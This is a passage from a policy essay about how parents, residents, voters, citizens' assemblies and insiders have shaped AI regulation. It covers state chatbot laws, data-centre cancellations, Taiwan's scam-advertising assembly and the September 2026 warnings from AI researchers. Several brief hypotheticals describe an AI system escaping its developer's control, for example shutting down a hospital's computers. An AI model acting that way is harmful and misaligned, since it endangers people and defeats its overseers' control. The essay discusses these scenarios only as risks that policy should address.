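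A tragedy can also reveal a fault without showing how common it is. If one child dies because a lift door has no sensor, a city doesn't need national statistics to justify requiring sensors. The argument works best when the remedy is cheap and closely tied to the fault. It supports crisis protocols and alerts to parents, and Ambrose also favours targeted safeguards against documented harms.

It is less convincing as a defence of broad bans. New York's new law bars chatbots from flattering minors or giving them "personal opinions" but doesn't define these terms, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. Age checks burden adults too, who may have to show identification to use a legal product. Even alerts can harm a teenager who is afraid of a parent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed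 SB 243, arguing that its suicide protocol requirement was vague and regulated speech. The objection about vagueness has some merit, but a legislature could fix this by specifying what a protocol must contain.

### The 99–1 vote

In the summer of 2025, Congress considered stopping states from passing most laws like these. Cruz had added the ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Encode also fought, to President Trump's main budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The 19th reported that parent advocates, state legislators and technology policy groups had opposed it, while the White House, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported it.

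The margin overstates how much senators disliked the ban, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost. The outcome depended on a handful of Republicans, because their party held 53 of the 100 seats. If all the Democrats opposed the ban, four Republicans were enough to defeat it.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most important of these. She first agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt some state laws, including those on children's online safety. Parents' groups and others objected that the exemptions were too weak. She then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban. Blackburn said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She sponsors that bill, and bereaved parents had campaigned for it for years.

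State officials had more direct influence over Republican senators. Forty attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and the 260 state lawmakers had written to Congress against the ban. They were defending their own powers, and a Republican senator can't easily dismiss the Republican governor of her state. Blackburn also had to consider musicians, because Tennessee had passed a law against unauthorised AI copies of people's voices.

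These officials might well have defeated the ban without the parents. But child safety was one of the few subjects Cruz felt he had to exempt, and it gave Blackburn a public reason to walk away. The parents probably made it harder to save the ban through a compromise, though Blackburn's decision had several causes that can't be neatly separated.

Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws tried again in late 2025, but Congress declined to put one in the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

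In June 2026 more than 150 state lawmakers objected to the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they described parents struggling to protect children from chatbots that recommend violence and self-harm. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was then rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

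### Dangers that have no witnesses yet

Someone who fears that AI could cause human extinction can't testify as Garcia did, because there is no victim yet, and after an extinction no one would be left to hold a hearing. The remedy is also harder to describe than an alert to a parent.

Smaller disasters could provide witnesses. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and shut down a hospital's computers, the patients' families could name the company and describe what happened. But legislators would probably write rules against that particular failure, as they responded to these deaths with suicide protocols. A much more capable system might fail in a way that no earlier victim had experienced. Waiting for witnesses also makes sense only if people can recover from the first serious accident.

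Testimony about real victims seems to help, though less than one might expect. Newsom vetoed the first strong bill on catastrophic risk and then the first strong bill on chatbots for children, and in each case he signed another bill about a year later. However, Adam's Law includes independent audits, which had been dropped from SB 53, the catastrophic risk law. Testimony about deaths may have made audits harder to refuse, but by 2026 the public was also more worried about AI, and OpenAI supported the bill.

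Parents may already have indirectly helped people who worry about catastrophe. Newsom signed SB 53 about three months after the 99–1 vote, and New York's law on frontier models followed in December. If Cruz's original ban had become law, both states would have had great difficulty enforcing those rules. Some of the parents who fought the ban were thinking about chatbots and social media, but they also helped protect the states' power to regulate far more dangerous systems.

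## Residents, voters and data centres

People who object to AI have won their clearest victories against data centres. In the first nine months of 2026, American developers cancelled data centres worth at least $260 billion after sustained local opposition, and in November voters approved new limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Hardly any of these residents and voters had technical credentials in AI, and many were thinking about their electricity bills.

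### Why a town can refuse a data centre

A company can train a frontier model without asking any local board, but to build the data centre where it trains the model, it usually needs permission to use the land, environmental permits and a large supply of electricity. Officials can refuse or delay each of these.

Residents have the most influence over zoning, the rules on what people may build in each part of a town or county. If a developer wants to put a data centre on farmland, the elected council or county board normally has to vote on rezoning it. The Standard State Zoning Enabling Act, a model law from the 1920s that most states copied, requires a public hearing before that vote. Under the act, if the owners of 20% of the adjoining land sign a formal protest, the rezoning needs three-quarters of the council's votes. That means six votes on a seven-member council, so two members can block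 a project. Some states still have a rule of this kind.

Council members need the votes of the people who speak at these hearings, and a few hundred angry residents can decide a small-town election. State commissions that regulate electricity companies hold hearings too, but in most states the governor appoints their members, so residents have less influence over them.

Some local governments also lack the authority to refuse data centres. Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026) describes how commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to pause data centre applications after lawyers questioned their authority to impose a pause.

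### Two rezoning fights

In 2025 a developer asked Matthews, a town near Charlotte, North Carolina, to rezone land for a data centre. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026), the project would have funded half the town's budget, and the developer promised environmentally friendly features. Residents overflowed the town's meetings. People in such disputes typically worry about electricity bills, wells, lost farmland, and the noise of servers and diesel generators. The mayor, John Higdon, said the calls, texts and emails he received were "999 to one against". He told the developer the council would reject the project unanimously, and the developer withdrew it in October before a vote.

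Higdon said any council member who voted for the project would have lost their seat. His explanation is more believable because the council was ready to give up a lot of money. This is some of the best evidence in these cases that non-experts caused a decision.

Residents of Saline Township, Michigan, also persuaded their board to reject a data centre, but did not stop it. The developer Related Digital wanted to rezone about 575 acres of farmland for the project, which would serve OpenAI and Oracle. The board refused 4 to 1 in September 2025. Two days later the developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township had unlawfully excluded a legitimate use of land. The small township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead in return for about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and other local needs. In December the state's utility commission, whose members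 the governor appoints, approved the electricity contracts. Construction then began on what Fortune describes as a $16 billion project.

Whether a local board's refusal holds therefore depends on its legal position and its budget for lawyers. The residents did get some money for the township that it might not have received if the board had simply said yes.

### How many projects residents have stopped

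Three organisations publish the main counts of data centre cancellations. Heatmap Pro, a market research service, surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports its figures. Relae, a climate consultancy formerly called Carbon Direct, runs a stricter tracker, described in Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes delays as well as cancellations. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the next quarter.

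| Tracker | Months of 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Announced investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | January–September | Cancelled after sustained local opposition | No total given | At least $260 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September | Cancelled after sustained local opposition | No total given | About $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped because of community opposition | 16 | $64 billion |
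| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |

Heatmap Pro's total for the same three months is twice Relae's, probably in part because Relae tries to establish the cause. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) explains the method Relae used for 46 projects that failed or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. Relae kept a project only if opposition led directly to a refusal, a political reversal or a stall, and left out those that failed for other reasons, such as trouble connecting to the grid. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that, of the 16 projects in Relae's latest count, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

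Many data centres run late without any protest, so it matters to separate the causes of delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate that up to half of the world's data centres due to open in 2026 could face delays, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. A developer who can't get enough electricity may blame local residents for the delay instead.

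The dollar figures are even less certain than the project counts. Heatmap News notes that only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so its total could be too low. It could also overstate the money lost, because a $10 billion campus is easy to announce and, according to Uptime Institute (2026), cancellations typically come very early, before anyone has spent money on physical infrastructure. All three organisations also sell research or advice about these disputes, which gives them a commercial reason to make the risk look large.

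Counts of cancelled projects can also exaggerate how much computing power residents have blocked. Suppose a company needs one data centre and applies in five towns, where four refuse and the fifth agrees. A tracker would record four cancellations, but the company would still get all the computing power it wanted, after some delay.

Even with these weaknesses, the number of stopped projects has clearly risen. Relae used the same approach to count seven in the third quarter of 2025 and 16 in the third quarter of 2026.

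Gutierrez found that the places that stopped projects were close to the American average, though slightly whiter and better off. Poorer areas with more non-white residents were almost absent. This could mean that residents of those areas find it harder to stop projects, but Gutierrez didn't compare the places that stopped projects with those where developers succeeded, so it could also partly reflect where companies want to build.

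### State moratoriums

In April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium, or temporary ban, on data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. On 14 July New York became the first state to impose one, through an executive order by Governor Kathy Hochul.

WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) reports that, for up to a year, New York will not issue environmental permits for data centres that would use more than 50 megawatts, with exceptions for hospitals, research centres and education. Meanwhile officials will write environmental standards and work on making data centres pay more for energy or supply their own. The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June with a threshold of 20 megawatts. Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign it, veto it or ask for changes.

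Residents probably helped bring about the order. Hochul's office complained of a "patchwork" of local moratoriums, which councils had adopted after local campaigns. The day before she acted, more than 30 state legislators and several community groups had asked for a halt to permits for a 500-megawatt project in Genesee County. But she was also running for re-election while electricity bills were rising, so she might have done something similar even without that project.

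New York's moratorium will probably have little effect on AI. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) cites a February Pew count of only six planned data centres in the state. WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Tech:NYC, a group that represents Google and Meta, warned that companies would move their investments elsewhere. If Tech:NYC is right, New York would lose jobs and AI development would continue.

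Texas matters much more, because about a quarter of the American data centre capacity due by 2030 will be there, according to an estimate in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced in 2026 that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials shut down the automatic system responsible. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott in November, said his pause was "in name only" and promised a real moratorium.

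### What residents object to

Few opponents of data centres give AI itself as their reason. In an August survey of 1,000 adults by academic researchers, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

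These answers may understate the role of AI, since people asked about a data centre naturally talk about the building itself. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. People who already dislike AI have little reason to tolerate a data centre's noise. Secrecy also angers residents. In the seven disputes that Gutierrez studied closely, they complained most consistently about non-disclosure agreements and undisclosed customers.

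The complaint about electricity is well founded. Fortune cites studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade, although wholesale power is only part of a household's bill.

Claims about water need more care because the effect of a data centre's use depends on the site. Tom's Hardware describes a data centre project that used 29 million gallons over 15 months without residents' knowledge, until the water pressure dropped. That is about 64,000 gallons a day, roughly what 200 American homes use. This would barely affect a large city's supply but could strain a small rural system.

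### Whether blocking a building changes AI policy

A council that refuses a data centre does not change how companies test their models, what they must report or when they may release them. Many of the limits that local voters approved in November apply to data centres above 25 megawatts, which would keep out the huge sites where companies train frontier models. But a resident of Ohio can still use a model trained in Texas, and would face the same danger if it escaped.

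Refusals can still slow AI development by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, though it is hard to estimate by how much. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the 25 projects Heatmap Pro counted as cancelled in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts. It compares this with a forecast that American data centres will need 106 gigawatts in 2035. The cancelled projects equal about 4% of that forecast, or less if developers rebuilt some of them elsewhere. Cancellations have risen a lot since then, so the effect in 2026 was probably larger.

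Some projects go ahead on the same site even after a city rejects them. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex the site of Project Blue, a proposed data centre that would have used city water. The developer switched to a design that needed far less water and continued outside the city limits, and state regulators approved the project's electricity supply in December. The council's decision helped people worried about the desert's water, but it didn't help those who hoped to slow AI.

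Limits on building, such as a moratorium, may also help companies that already have approved or operating data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects projects with final approval, and that operating data centres could earn higher rents as new ones become harder to build.

Local opposition to data centres is less useful to someone whose main fear is losing control of AI than to someone who wants lower bills and a quiet street, which a zoning vote can secure. If enough places refuse at once, they could delay AI development for a while, but that would not make the next model safer.

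### The November ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, about half of them in Ohio. They favoured limits in every case except Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra review of large industrial projects. According to Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026), voters favoured limits in 46 of 47 measures over the whole year. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of November's measures began as citizens' initiatives, which residents put on the ballot themselves.

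Many of the measures only cap electricity use, pause construction for a period such as 180 days, or require public approval for large projects, so Mother Jones is wrong that voters in all the other places banned data centres or halted every planned one. A few measures ban data centres completely. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, passed bans with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

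In these places non-experts set the agenda, in many cases chose the text, and made the decision. No other channel gave the public so much authority. But 40 wins out of 41 overstates how strongly the country as a whole feels, because residents collect signatures mainly where a project has already upset people.

### What voters said about AI

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor. News reports quickly treated the combined 56% as evidence that AI had become a leading issue. In the same poll, 76% opposed a new data centre in their community.

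According to Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*, the research firm SSRS planned to interview about 75,000 voters for the poll before election day and about 25,000 at polling places in 15 states. Some of the first group had joined an online panel through advertising instead of random selection, and SSRS adjusted for this. SSRS did the work for NBC, CBS, CNN, the Associated Press and others together, so their similar results don't confirm each other.

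The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. The question combined AI with data centres, so a voter worried only about her electricity bill and a voter who feared human extinction could both have answered "crucial". We can't tell from the answers how many voters had each concern.

As in Pew's earlier survey, voters could call as many issues important as they liked, and AI again came well behind the top issues, even when combined with data centres. Roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, about the same as for the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to choose the country's most important problem from six options, 39% chose the economy and 33% the state of democracy (Adevărul, *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*, 2026). AI wasn't among the options, so the exit poll can't show whether more voters had come to see AI as a priority than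 the few who chose it in The Argument's earlier poll.

Voters very likely came to care more about data centres during 2026, because candidates campaigned on them and opposition rose sharply. It is much less clear that they came to care more about frontier models.

### Did data centres decide any races?

Democrats won several races in which they had attacked data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and won his seat. The researchers writing in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. Opposition to data centres may have led some people to support Democrats, but people also adopt the views of candidates they already like, and a survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations.

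Other explanations for the Democrats' victory are at least as strong. President Trump's approval in the CBS exit poll was 38%, and roughly six in ten voters said he was a factor in their vote for the House. Most Republicans who opposed a local data centre still voted Republican. In Texas, Abbott had announced a pause before he lost, so voters weren't choosing between a candidate who wanted limits and one who openly rejected them.

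### Money for and against AI regulation

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't give any to a candidate's campaign. The largest AI companies and investors fund committees on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* (Urwin, 2026) describes Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman helped launch to support light regulation, and two committees that Meta set up for state elections. On the other side, former members of Congress Chris Stewart and Brad Carson founded two super PACs and a non-profit, Public First. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million.

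Mother Jones cites an estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns on the ballot measures by about 100 to 1. The estimate comes from Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes the companies, but if it is roughly right, the industry gained very little from its spending. The same article mentions Elon Musk's $474 million, but that went to Republicans and conservative causes in general, so counting it all as spending on AI would be misleading.

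The clearest test of this money's effect on a candidate's race came in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator with a degree in computer science who had co-written the RAISE Act, ran for Congress on AI safety. He proposed independent testing of frontier models and a possible "kill switch". The district is safely Democratic, so the deciding contest was the party's primary on 23 June 2026. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that AI super PACs spent over $27 million on it. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, and committees that favour regulation spent well over twice that to help him.

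Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by about 35% to 39%. The result was not clearly a victory for the AI industry, because Lasher had started as the favourite. He had worked for Hochul and for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, who endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to back him. The attacks may have helped Bores by making him better known. Nobody can say how many votes he would have won without any of the AI money, but more of it was spent for him than against him, so he might have lost by more.

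A voter who wanted strict AI rules could reasonably have supported either man. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his "cues" from either of the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in the seat.

Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other politicians than about this one seat. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, who lost, and Congress became much friendlier to the industry. Brown returned to the Senate two years later after campaigning against data centres, which suggests that such a threat can weaken when voters are angry enough about something else.

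### What the new Congress can claim

After the election, some senior House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new data centres, but Trump strongly supports building them and could veto a bill. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) use the exit poll and the ballot measures to argue that the Senate should hold public hearings on AI early in 2027, with workers, teachers and parents testifying alongside scientists.

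The results justify that modest request. They also give legislators good reason to make data centres pay for their own electricity and to stop developers from negotiating in secret. They are much weaker evidence that voters want compulsory safety tests for frontier models, because none of the measures covered testing. A senator arguing for testing would do better to cite Quinnipiac's September poll, which included a direct question about safety standards.

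## Taiwan's citizens' assembly on scam advertising

A citizens' assembly usually gives its members more time and information than voters get for ballot measures on data centres, but unlike those voters, the members can only advise. The best-known assembly on AI met in Taiwan in March 2024 to discuss scam advertisements made with AI. Officials were already drafting a law against these advertisements when the assembly met, and the law passed and seems to have worked. The popular version of the story leaves out the earlier drafting, so that the public asks for action, the government passes a law within months, and the advertisements almost disappear.

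### One afternoon online

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by the programmer Audrey Tang, commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to run the assembly with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Scams were only part of the subject. The lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists false information, deepfakes and forged media among the problems discussed. Three of the assembly's four questions were about how online platforms should use AI to deal with false information. The other was whether platforms should regulate themselves more or the government should supervise them more.

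The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes the process:

1. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers through the government's official 111 service. They got 1,760 valid responses, or fewer than one for every 100 messages.
2. From these people they chose a group that matched the population by gender, age and region. They also recruited people who worked in digital industries.
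3. Participants received a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, on which seven experts had advised. They also watched two short videos.
4. On 23 March, 447 people met online in 44 groups of about ten. Software timed the speakers, set their order, encouraged quiet members to talk and produced a transcript. Each group chose two questions for a panel of experts.
5. Participants filled in a survey before and after the discussions, and 436 people completed both.

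This method, called deliberative polling, measures how individuals' opinions change, so the group doesn't have to agree on a text. Tang has described something closer to a negotiation, in which people had to convince "the nine other people at the same table" before an idea could advance. In Tang's account, three ideas survived a final vote, with more than 85% of participants happy with the package and the rest able to live with it. The ministry's report doesn't mention a vote on a package or say that AI summarised the discussions. It credits the university with analysing people's views.

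The participants were less typical of Taiwan's population than the selection method suggests. About 88% had a college or graduate degree. Around 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of the workforce. The assembly therefore included few people who had no degree or did not need a computer or the internet for work, and these people may be vulnerable to different scams.

Most proposals were popular both before and after the discussions. Afterwards, 85.3% agreed that platforms should take primary responsibility for the integrity of information, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both, so these results are little help to a minister choosing between them. The largest change was in support for platforms disclosing the algorithms they use to analyse content, which fell from 83.1% to 55.6%.

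### Comparing the results with the law

The Cabinet approved the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 9 May 2024, and the legislature passed it on 12 July (Chung, 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). The table compares the assembly's results with the law as described in Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*.

| What participants wanted or asked about | What the law requires | Earlier government action |
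|---|---|---|
| Substantial fines for platforms (85.5%) | Fines of up to NT$10 million (about US$345,000), or more for serious violations | Fines over scam investment advertisements in 2023 |
| Labels on AI-generated content (89.7%) | A notice on advertisements that use an AI-made likeness of a person | No dated draft available |
| An anonymous digital ID for each user | Identity checks on advertisers and the people who pay for the advertisements | Identity checks for financial advertisers in a 2023 law |
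| A way to enforce penalties against foreign companies | A legal representative in Taiwan | Tang described this as planned four days after the assembly |
| Disclosure of algorithms (55.6%) | A yearly report on removed advertisements and suspended accounts, but not on algorithms | None found |

Tang credits the assembly with the identity checks and with making platforms share liability for victims' losses. The ministry's published results include no question about either measure. An anonymous ID for every user is also different from a rule that makes advertisers identify themselves. The liability is narrower than Tang suggests. According to Winkler Partners, a platform may have to share the cost if it fails to act on a suspected scam within 24 hours of learning of it, or fails to suspend the advertiser and give the police the required information.

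### Was the law already on its way?

The Cabinet had adopted an anti-fraud strategy in July 2022 (Ministry of Justice). By October 2023, platforms had to remove a fraudulent investment advertisement within 24 hours of a police notice or pay a fine (Taipei Times, 2023). On 7 March 2024, Tang told legislators that the digital ministry would take over regulating large advertising platforms (Taipei Times, 2024). Tang also hoped the legislature would quickly amend the law on electronic signatures to make impersonation harder. Two weeks later, two days before the assembly, the Interior Ministry said it was drafting a special anti-fraud law and would send it to the legislature in late April, according to another Taipei Times (2024) report.

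Four days after the assembly, Tang told visiting Stanford researchers that the government would require all advertisers to use digital signatures. In the transcript on SayIt (2024), Tang says that the participants favoured the idea but does not say that it came from them.

Regulators' frustration with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a more convincing explanation for why Taiwan extended identity checks from financial advertisers to all advertisers. Meta asked for more time to comply with the 2023 law and then failed to satisfy the regulators, according to a Reuters investigation based on the company's internal documents (republished in Carrier Management, 2025).

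The government would therefore almost certainly have passed an anti-fraud law without the assembly, and the law would probably have included identity checks. The assembly is more likely to have influenced the rule on AI-made likenesses. But the ministry says only that the rule was "in line with public expectations", which doesn't show that the assembly led to it. Labels were also a common proposal by then, and without a draft from before 23 March, outsiders can't tell whether the rule was already included.

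The assembly probably gave the government some useful support. Tang was anxious to avoid the appearance of censorship, and a minister can answer accusations of censorship more easily with evidence that ordinary people want fines and labels. On 17 April the ministry also discussed the participants' concerns with large technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of letting a government centre test their language models. The legislature needed less persuading, since an opposition member had already complained in March that the ministry was failing to curb fraud.

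The ministry commissioned the assembly, so the participants had its attention from the start. But the issue was already on the agenda, their effect on the text is unproven, and the decision would most likely have been the same without them. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) lists changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour as the event's impact, but not a change in policy.

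### How far scam advertisements fell

The identity checks took effect in January 2025. By the end of that year, the ministry told Reuters, stricter regulation had cut the rate of investment scam advertisements by 96% and impersonation scam advertisements by 94%. Both figures are the ministry's assessment of its own policy.

In Meta's internal tests, checking advertisers' identities in Taiwan and Singapore had a much smaller immediate effect, reducing scam advertisements by up to 29%. The two results can both be right, because other measures could have removed most of the remaining scam advertisements over the year. Taiwan also scanned Meta's platforms with its own AI system, opened a website where people could report scams, and fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations in 2025.

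Tang has called the problem "all but solved", which is an overstatement. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reported in September 2026 that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan since March 2024, or more than 12,000 a day. Most of these may have been removed before many people saw them, but scammers are evidently still posting them. In the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Taiwan’s 2025 misinformation survey*, 75% of respondents said they had received suspicious messages about investments. Many of those were probably private messages, which the advertising rules don't cover.

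Some of the harm also moved abroad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its systems showed the same advertisements more often in other countries. An assembly of only Taiwanese people had little reason to consider this.

The participants asked whether fines might be lower than the profits from breaking the rules, a question that required no technical training. Meta's staff later made this comparison for Taiwan and found that the fines would exceed the company's total profits there, so Meta rushed to comply.

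### Two panels with other recipients

In Britain, a civil-society group called Connected by Data set up the People's Panel on AI in 2023. Its 11 members, chosen by lot from the public, followed the public events around the government's AI Safety Summit that November. They heard from experts, discussed what they had learned and made seven recommendations, including a global body to govern AI and a central role for citizens in British AI policy.

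The panel is better evidence that ordinary people can discuss AI policy sensibly than that ministers will listen to them. No ministry had commissioned it, so none had to reply. Three years later, no policy seems to have come from it, and the government still hasn't introduced the binding AI regulation that Labour promised. Eleven people are also too few to reflect a population of tens of millions, even with careful selection.

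In Collective Constitutional AI, another 2023 project, the public's input went to a company that could act on it immediately. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that was also a partner of Taiwan's digital ministry, to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on each other's. The organisers kept the principles that had broad support across groups of people who otherwise disagreed. Roughly half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the public's list and found it about as capable as a model trained on the company's list, and less biased on a standard test.

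The public thus changed a text that in turn changed a model, but only in an experiment. Anthropic didn't adopt the whole list for its products, though in 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3. Its own staff led the writing of a much longer constitution, which replaced that one in January 2026. A company can act on public advice faster than a legislature, but it can drop the advice just as easily, and its principles don't bind competitors. The participants voted on statements without discussing them in groups, so the project was closer to an interactive survey than to an assembly.

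### Are assemblies worth the trouble?

The worst fault of a consultation is that people with a strong personal interest send most of the responses, and an assembly can reduce this problem. Artists dominated the 2025 letters to the White House, but a well-chosen group of 447 people would include only a handful of them. Selection can't remove the problem completely because people still decide whether to answer the invitation. In Taiwan, well-educated people were much more likely to take part.

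The other main argument is that participants learn before they judge. In Taiwan the learning was modest, with the average score on a factual quiz rising from about 3.5 to 4.0 correct answers. The fall in support for disclosing algorithms may mean that participants realised scammers could use published algorithms to avoid detection, or that the experts steered them towards the platforms' view. The ministry doesn't explain the change, and its report describes no comparison group that took the surveys without joining the discussions.

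Organisers can influence an assembly's result by how they frame the questions. Three of Taiwan's four questions were based on the assumption that platforms should use AI to fight false information, which made it awkward to argue that they should use less of it. The handbook did include opposing arguments, and participants gave the assembly's platform 7.6 out of 10 for considering opposing views. Still, organisers could reduce the risk by letting critics help write the questions as well as the answers, and by letting participants add their own proposals and vote on them.

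Cost is a weaker objection. Climate Assembly UK, which met over several weekends in 2020, cost about £520,000 for 108 members. That is expensive compared with a web form, but small compared with the cost of a bad national policy. Meeting online, as Taiwan's assembly did, avoids the cost of hotels and travel, though its single afternoon gave people far less time to learn.

The hardest problem is that governments can ignore the advice. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. In Ireland, by contrast, an assembly recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. Elected officials should keep the right to reject bad advice, since nobody voted for the assembly members. But a government could promise in advance to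 answer each recommendation by a set date and give reasons for any it rejects. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs promised much less, saying in *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI to promote* that people's views would provide "important references" for policy.

### Catastrophic risk

No government seems to have asked a citizens' assembly whether companies should build superintelligence, or how much risk of a catastrophe would be acceptable. The Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI came closer than most in 2023, when they ran an online exercise in which about 1,000 Americans ranked their concerns about AI risks. But OpenAI had no duty to act on the results. So there is no good evidence yet about what an assembly on catastrophic risk would recommend, or whether a government would follow its recommendations.

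A citizens' assembly on AI risk would be harder to run well than Taiwan's. Almost everyone there had seen a scam advertisement, so participants could check what the experts told them against their own experience. Participants in an assembly on AI risk couldn't do this with a claim that a future model might escape human control, so the choice of experts would matter much more. Researchers who think the danger is remote would give a very different briefing from those who think it is close.

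The organisers could test how much the briefing influences the recommendations by dividing 400 people at random into two assemblies. Researchers worried about catastrophe would lead the briefing in one and sceptics in the other, with the opposing side allowed to reply in both. If the two assemblies still recommended similar rules, such as compulsory testing before a company releases a frontier model, it would be difficult to dismiss the result as the work of whoever wrote the handbook. If the assemblies disagreed sharply, policymakers would learn that the advice depended mostly on the briefing.

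## The insider warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Within a day, members of Congress were calling for a special session, a new regulator and a ban on superintelligence. Authors and campaigners outside the companies had given similar warnings for years and got far less response. Coxon was an expert, so his case helps to show what technical standing adds to a warning. His standing brought him enormous attention, but by early December Congress had passed no law on frontier models.

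### From a resignation to a White House accord

Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In seven posts he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". However, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that current models could do serious damage by hacking but weren't intelligent enough to cause extinction.

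People who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

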